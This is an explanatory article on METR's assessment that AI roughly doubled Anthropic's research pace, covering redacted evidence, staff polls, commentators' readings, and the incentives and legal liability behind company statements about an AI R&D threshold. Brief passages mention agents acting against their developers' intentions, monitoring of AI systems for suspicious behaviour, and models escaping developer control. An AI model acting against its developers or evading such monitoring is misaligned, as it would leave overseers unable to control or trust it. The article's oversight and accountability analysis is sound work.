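### Faster research, still directed by people

METR's findings support parts of both public accounts. On productivity, researchers said AI had changed what they could do. One, whom Brinsa cites, recalled that a day or two of coding used to deter people from some experiments. With AI, they tried many more ideas. METR judged the interviews and surveys to be consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

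METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions might come soon. Most of the speedup came from people using AI as an assistant.

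A model can therefore remain a poor substitute for a researcher even as progress doubles, as METR had warned in its May review. So the summer system cards could have been accurate in placing the models well below Anthropic's engineers.

METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It saw a significant risk that further gains in ability would make progress even faster. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its current view.

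### The twelvefold polls

Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. On average, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company. Emoji votes on Slack are normally visible to colleagues, so early answers may also have influenced later ones. METR had already found in May that Anthropic's staff survey, which was much more formal than these polls, provided little evidence about risk.

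A twelvefold uplift would also imply faster progress than METR found. Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift that large would make progress about three times as fast, at the very top of the range METR considered unsurprising. A 1.7-fold speedup from AI would require an uplift of about 3.8. If the formula is roughly right, the staff overestimated their gain by a factor of about three.

In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling its progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. By October the reported gain had only tripled, yet progress had roughly doubled. This comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions in different ways, and part of the acceleration had other causes. Still, unless staff had become far more modest in their answers, the April estimate was probably much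 too high, as Greenblatt had argued.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

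These redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to assess than others. Outsiders can at least discuss the 1.9-fold rise in the index, because METR published the result and described how it varied with the assumptions. They have much less information for judging the claims that AI caused most of the acceleration and that no large bottleneck is near. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Publishing the evidence might therefore have produced more disagreement rather than a clear answer.

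Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a tradeoff that the company was still assessing, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

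This is a good argument for hiding the techniques that produced the gains. It is weaker for broad estimates, such as how much faster algorithms were improving, though competitors might learn something even from those. Even where it holds, Anthropic could let more people check the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material. A second group of researchers could also read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and say whether they agreed with METR.

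The arrangement was better in one respect than the one for METR's May review, which Anthropic could have blocked from publication entirely. But Anthropic removed nothing from the May review, whereas this time METR had to publish conclusions without much of the support for them. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### How commentators read the result

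Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" its doubling threshold, and Cotra concluded that the company seemed to have crossed that threshold already.

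That conclusion depends on the baseline. Cotra describes the threshold as relative to Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to its research. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, a period it said may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a pace 25% faster than in that period, a 1.9-fold rise would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

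Cotra also worked out how much AI must be helping researchers if progress has doubled. Her argument runs in three steps:

- Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.
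- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 times.
- Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and they now use them up faster. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes an uplift that grows over time, and by now it might be about tenfold.

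Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 for a doubling falls within Cotra's range before she allows for discoveries getting harder, so that allowance accounts for most of their difference. Her tenfold figure is for serial uplift, and she notes that it is surprisingly close to the twelvefold figure from the polls. The agreement means little, though, because METR regards the polls as very weak evidence and Cotra calls her own number very uncertain. She also assumes that Anthropic's human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate. If the researcher who credited hiring was right, AI accounts for less of the gap.

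Cotra writes in the post's subtitle that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's measurement doesn't show whether it does, because METR measured only one change of slope. The pace could keep rising, or it could have settled at about twice the old rate. Cotra's third step could even support a slowdown. If maintaining the new pace takes ever more help from AI, progress will fall back toward the old pace unless the models keep becoming more useful to researchers.

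Mowshowitz reached a similarly grim view but was not surprised. He thinks progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, and that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. He changed his expectations only slightly and criticized those who had to change theirs a lot, including METR's team, for having expected too little. He also inferred from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is plausible, since METR said the best evidence was missing, but METR's team was partly divided over the same evidence.

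Brinsa was more sceptical about how far the number can be relied on. He stressed the wide range of estimates, the slow period before late 2025 and the fact that ten quick experiments can still yield nothing worth keeping. But he didn't dispute that Anthropic had sped up. His main complaint was that the public learns so little about it, and so late. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

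### Earlier estimates

METR's figure was higher than most earlier ones, although the estimates don't all measure the same thing.

| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | He had no access to internal data |
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times | It gave a ceiling, and for research rather than benchmark scores |
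| Private version of the same report (Brinsa) | Just below 2 times | Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 (Mowshowitz) | At least 1.5 times | It is a lower bound |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card (Infobae) | 1.7 times | It left out newer models that METR included |
| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times | Other assumptions gave 1.1 to 2.9 |

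The public and private versions of the August report differed most in how they described AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this. In the private version, Anthropic added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

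METR assessed that report in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. According to KSL, METR also said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. This is a more serious criticism than the one it made of the February report, when it criticized the evidence but agreed with the conclusion.

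No comparable outside study of OpenAI or Google had appeared by mid-November. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all given METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot examined whether agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions, but did not measure how much the agents sped up research. OpenAI's agents run for more hours per researcher than they did in the summer, but nobody outside the company has estimated whether its models are improving faster as a result.

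## Who gains from each statement, and who answers for it if it is false?

In its August report, Anthropic put the speedup of its research at less than a factor of two, where METR would have written "roughly two". The numbers hardly differ, but Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so only the company's own wording puts it clearly below the threshold. A company in this position benefits from seeming fast when it sells products and shares, but also from seeming to be below the threshold, because its safety policy would require it to do more if it crossed it.

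### What a high productivity figure can earn

A high productivity figure helps sell coding agents and can lead investors to expect rapid progress, which Anthropic needs them to expect. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Only $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, but Anthropic can hardly afford the rest unless its models become far more useful.

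On 18 November Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading, so the engineers who answer productivity surveys also had a small stake in the result.

The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* describes a typical prospectus as partly due diligence and partly a sales pitch. Even a warning that AI may soon double a company's pace can help to sell shares, because an investor may see a reason to buy where a regulator will see a risk. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) acknowledges that sceptics could dismiss this part of Anthropic's prospectus as promotion, but treats Claude's gains in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity this year as a reason to take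 it seriously. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic played down the danger in the prospectus to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

### What a finding below the threshold can save

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's policy, once the company meets the AI R&D threshold it plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also aims to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. These measures take staff and computing power that could otherwise go into the next model.

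Caution also delays releases. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that at the end of November Amodei announced six extra weeks of calibration for each new model, at least until January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to security, compliance and safeguards. Amodei said that no incident at the company had prompted the decision. Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks at its third-quarter rate, so losing 5% of its sales over that time because of a late model would cost it nearly $400 million. The delay would also shorten its estimated lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers by between an eighth and a quarter, if they did not slow down as well.

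Admitting that a model is dangerous could also help the company's opponents in court. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A company's own finding that its model had crossed a danger threshold would be useful evidence of what the company knew.

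Anthropic used to have more to lose by crossing a threshold. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another post by Mowshowitz, reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that the current version of the policy abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is under control. Crossing the threshold now brings extra work and expense but not an automatic halt, which may be partly why Anthropic was willing to announce the crossing.

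### What pulls the other way

Exaggeration can also hurt Anthropic and its founders. Greenblatt points out in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that Anthropic has an incentive to hype AI progress, but its plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on people trusting what it reports about its models. If outsiders catch the company inflating a code figure, they may also doubt its next warning. The founders also have a financial reason to be careful, because they cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year. If someone exposed a false claim within that time, they would probably lose more than they had gained from it.

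Anthropic's staff can also check the company's claims, since thousands of them use Claude every day and some can look up the records behind a published figure. They are better placed to check a count of code than a judgment about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff would notice if Claude had written 40% of the code and the company claimed 80%, but they disagreed about how much AI was speeding up research. Greenblatt also doubts that the company always corrects errors that suit it. He describes a pattern of convenient misconceptions, most of them among its own employees, that some of its leaders knew were false and did not correct.

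A company that wants regulation has a reason to stress how capable its models are, even when this makes the company look dangerous. Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the whole industry to slow down. A cynic could add that rules for everyone would protect a company that is already ahead. Amodei answered this kind of suspicion in a reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz summarizes. He listed decisions that had hurt Anthropic considerably, including its delay of Mythos and its clash with the Pentagon, and pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. He is right, and the same applies to the company's other statements. Anthropic had motives to report both fast and slow progress, so we can't tell from motive alone which report is false.

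### The prospectus and the Mythos 5.2 card

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 1 June 2026 and published the prospectus on 26 October. It then rewrote one paragraph about the speed of its research twice in two weeks. Between the rewrites, it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. Zinner's newsletter article, which credits a bot as co-author, quotes all four documents.

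| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a "significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" its threshold. It had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
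| 10 November | Second amendment | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes the same change between the two amendments. In the second, Anthropic also dropped the statement that it had not designated any model. That statement described what the company had done rather than what its models could do, so it would have been true even if Anthropic had a very dangerous model that nobody had assessed yet.

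Anthropic set its price range of $70 to $78 on the same day as the second amendment, and later sold the shares above that range. The news evidently didn't scare investors off, and may even have attracted some. But the price also reflected new financial results and market sentiment, so we can't tell from it how investors reacted to the announcement.

### How one model and the company can get different verdicts

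A developer can reach Anthropic's threshold in two ways. The first is to have a single model that could replace the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. In the card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to this. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress, which describes a series of models rather than any single model.

Suppose a company's models gained 10 points a year on some index before AI helped much with research. They now gain 18, and the company expects 23 once its next models do part of the work. A verdict on its newest released model is "not met" because that model has not doubled the pace, but the verdict on the company is "met" because it expects a doubling.

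Anthropic's determination may imply more than a doubling. Zinner notes that the policy also requires the trend to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. If Anthropic applied its policy as written, it expects its research to speed up further.

The two verdicts can both be true, but someone who read only the card would have learned much less than someone who read the amendment. Anthropic was presumably close to its decision when it issued the card and could have said so there, but it wrote only that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration". By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so the determination was public only in part of a paragraph in a filing of about 400 pages.

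Outsiders can't do much to check Anthropic's forecast. In the amendment, the company doesn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the speedup it expects from them. It also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the underlying data and that further reports would follow.

### Liability to investors

US law treats a prospectus more strictly than almost anything else a company publishes. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, was false or misleading on a material point when it took effect. A point is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the executives who sign the filing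 can also be personally liable, unless they show they took reasonable care to check it.

These rules give a company a strong reason to update its warnings. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders go ahead with a case against Alphabet for warning that a security failure might happen when, they said, it already had. On 2 November Anthropic removed a problem of this kind by changing its warning that it might miss an acceleration to a statement that it had missed one. SEC staff may have asked for the change. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the staff can ask a company to expand on risks or substantiate claims about its business, but also that many changes have other causes. Nobody reviews a podcast interview in this way before it is released.

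Section 11 applies to the text in force when the registration statement takes effect, so Anthropic has to answer for its later claim that it has met the threshold, and the earlier "may imminently meet" no longer matters much. But a judgement about future models is largely an opinion, and the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. Buyers would have to show, for example, that Anthropic didn't believe the opinion or made it misleading by leaving out facts about its basis. They would also need to have lost money. Section 11 damages can't be measured from more than the offering price, and the shares opened at $111.50, so the price would have to fall by about a quarter before anyone who paid $83 had a loss.

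Developers are easier to hold to account for false statements about the past, provided that the statements are specific enough to test. Anthropic's figure of more than 90% for Claude's "contributions" appears to be such a statement, but it is harder to prove false because "contributions" is undefined.

Interviews and blog posts come under a different rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private companies. A shareholder suing under it has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Courts also tend to dismiss vague optimism as "puffery" that no reasonable investor would rely on. Amodei's remark about 90% of code, which he qualified a moment later, would probably make a weak case.

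Regulators have used these laws against false claims about AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company that sells technology to restaurants, had misled investors about a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC didn't fine the company. A developer that reported its agents' successes without mentioning how often researchers had stepped in would make a similar omission, although OpenAI did publish its figures on human intervention.

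OpenAI will probably face the same rules soon. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June and is likely to list by early 2027. If it repeats its claims about agent-workdays or a "research intern" in a prospectus, buyers of its shares will be able to sue over them without proving intent.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

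Securities law protects people who buy shares, not people whom a dangerous model might hurt. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer to protecting the second group. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with the $400 million Anthropic would lose in the example of a delayed model.

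SB 53 might not cover a false claim such as "AI has less than doubled our pace." Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of several ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control, and speeding up research is not one of them. Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated R&D as very low, however, is clearly about catastrophic risk. If that rating proved wrong, the company could still point to its tests and survey as evidence of good faith.

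The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined for breaking it or for misdescribing how they follow it. Calvin also complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If only the weaker document counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise about AI R&D in its Responsible Scaling Policy without any penalty under that part of the law.

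New York's RAISE Act also allows the state's attorney general to sue large developers for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. No penalty for a false statement under SB 53 seems to have become public by the end of November 2026, and it is unclear how a court would decide whether a threshold verdict was "reasonable".

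Congress could also replace parts of these laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Mowshowitz, discusses a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would override some state rules. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that common federal standards for disclosing tests and reporting incidents make sense, and that the draft leaves whistleblower laws and the states' common law on liability in place. Mowshowitz thought the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify overriding state rules. Anthropic was proposing changes to the rules under which it would have to answer for its own statements.

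### Weighing an interested statement

Since motives point both ways and penalties are uncertain, a reader needs some other way to decide how far to believe a company. A useful method is to ask how much likelier the company would be to make the statement if it were true than if it were false:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if true) / (chance of the statement if false)

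Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3) to the claim that AI writes at least 80% of a company's production code. The chief executive then says in an interview that AI writes "nearly all" of the code. He would say this 90% of the time if the claim were true, but because he is enthusiastic and nobody will check, he would also say it 60% of the time if it were false. His remark therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), and the reader should now think the claim 50% likely.

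Suppose the company instead publishes a figure of 82% in a document its lawyers have reviewed, and defines it as the share of merged lines. Many companies with such a figure would keep it private, so the chance of publication is only 50% if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the chance is 5%, because an error could harm the company and several employees could expose it. Publication therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten, to 20 to 3, or a probability of about 87%.

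Companies can also choose what to publish. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, complain that developers report on the automation of their research voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. In the example, if a company could pick the most flattering of several definitions of code, it might have a 25% chance of publishing a figure above 80% even if the claim were false in the ordinary sense. The figure would then only double the odds that the claim is true, making it 57% likely. A definition therefore helps most when the company chose it before seeing the result or has used it for several years.

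The same question applies to promises. On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Almost any chief executive in his position would have written something similar whether or not he meant it, so the promise is weak evidence of his intentions. The six-week delay is better evidence, because a company that didn't care about safety would be less likely to accept it.

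Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold is harder to judge. Meeting the threshold brought extra duties, which gave the company a reason to keep quiet and so makes the statement more credible. But buyers are much more likely to sue over a missing warning than an unnecessary one, so a careful lawyer might have recommended the wording even if the company was far from sure. The announcement may also have pleased some investors.

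### Specific claims in system cards

Greenblatt reached a similar view of Anthropic's statements in 2025, after looking into the 90% claim. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even on simple questions, unless something more official backs them up. He thought such remarks were probably least reliable when Amodei had an incentive to mislead, as he did about whether his own prediction had come true. But Greenblatt believes "specific, precise, and non-speculative claims" in Anthropic's system cards, because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. He doesn't list these mechanisms, but a card has several authors, colleagues who review it and outside readers who compare it with the previous one.

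A precise and honest claim can still rest on weak evidence. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, for instance, gave a specific result but couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance. Review by colleagues is more likely to catch a wrong number than a bad question.

Greenblatt partly allows for this by limiting his trust to claims that aren't speculative. The number of lines Claude merged in May is on record, but a claim about whether a model could replace a researcher within three months is a forecast, even if it appears in the same kind of document and includes a number. Anthropic's August finding was also partly a forecast. METR thought it could plausibly be wrong, though Zinner says most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it was right.
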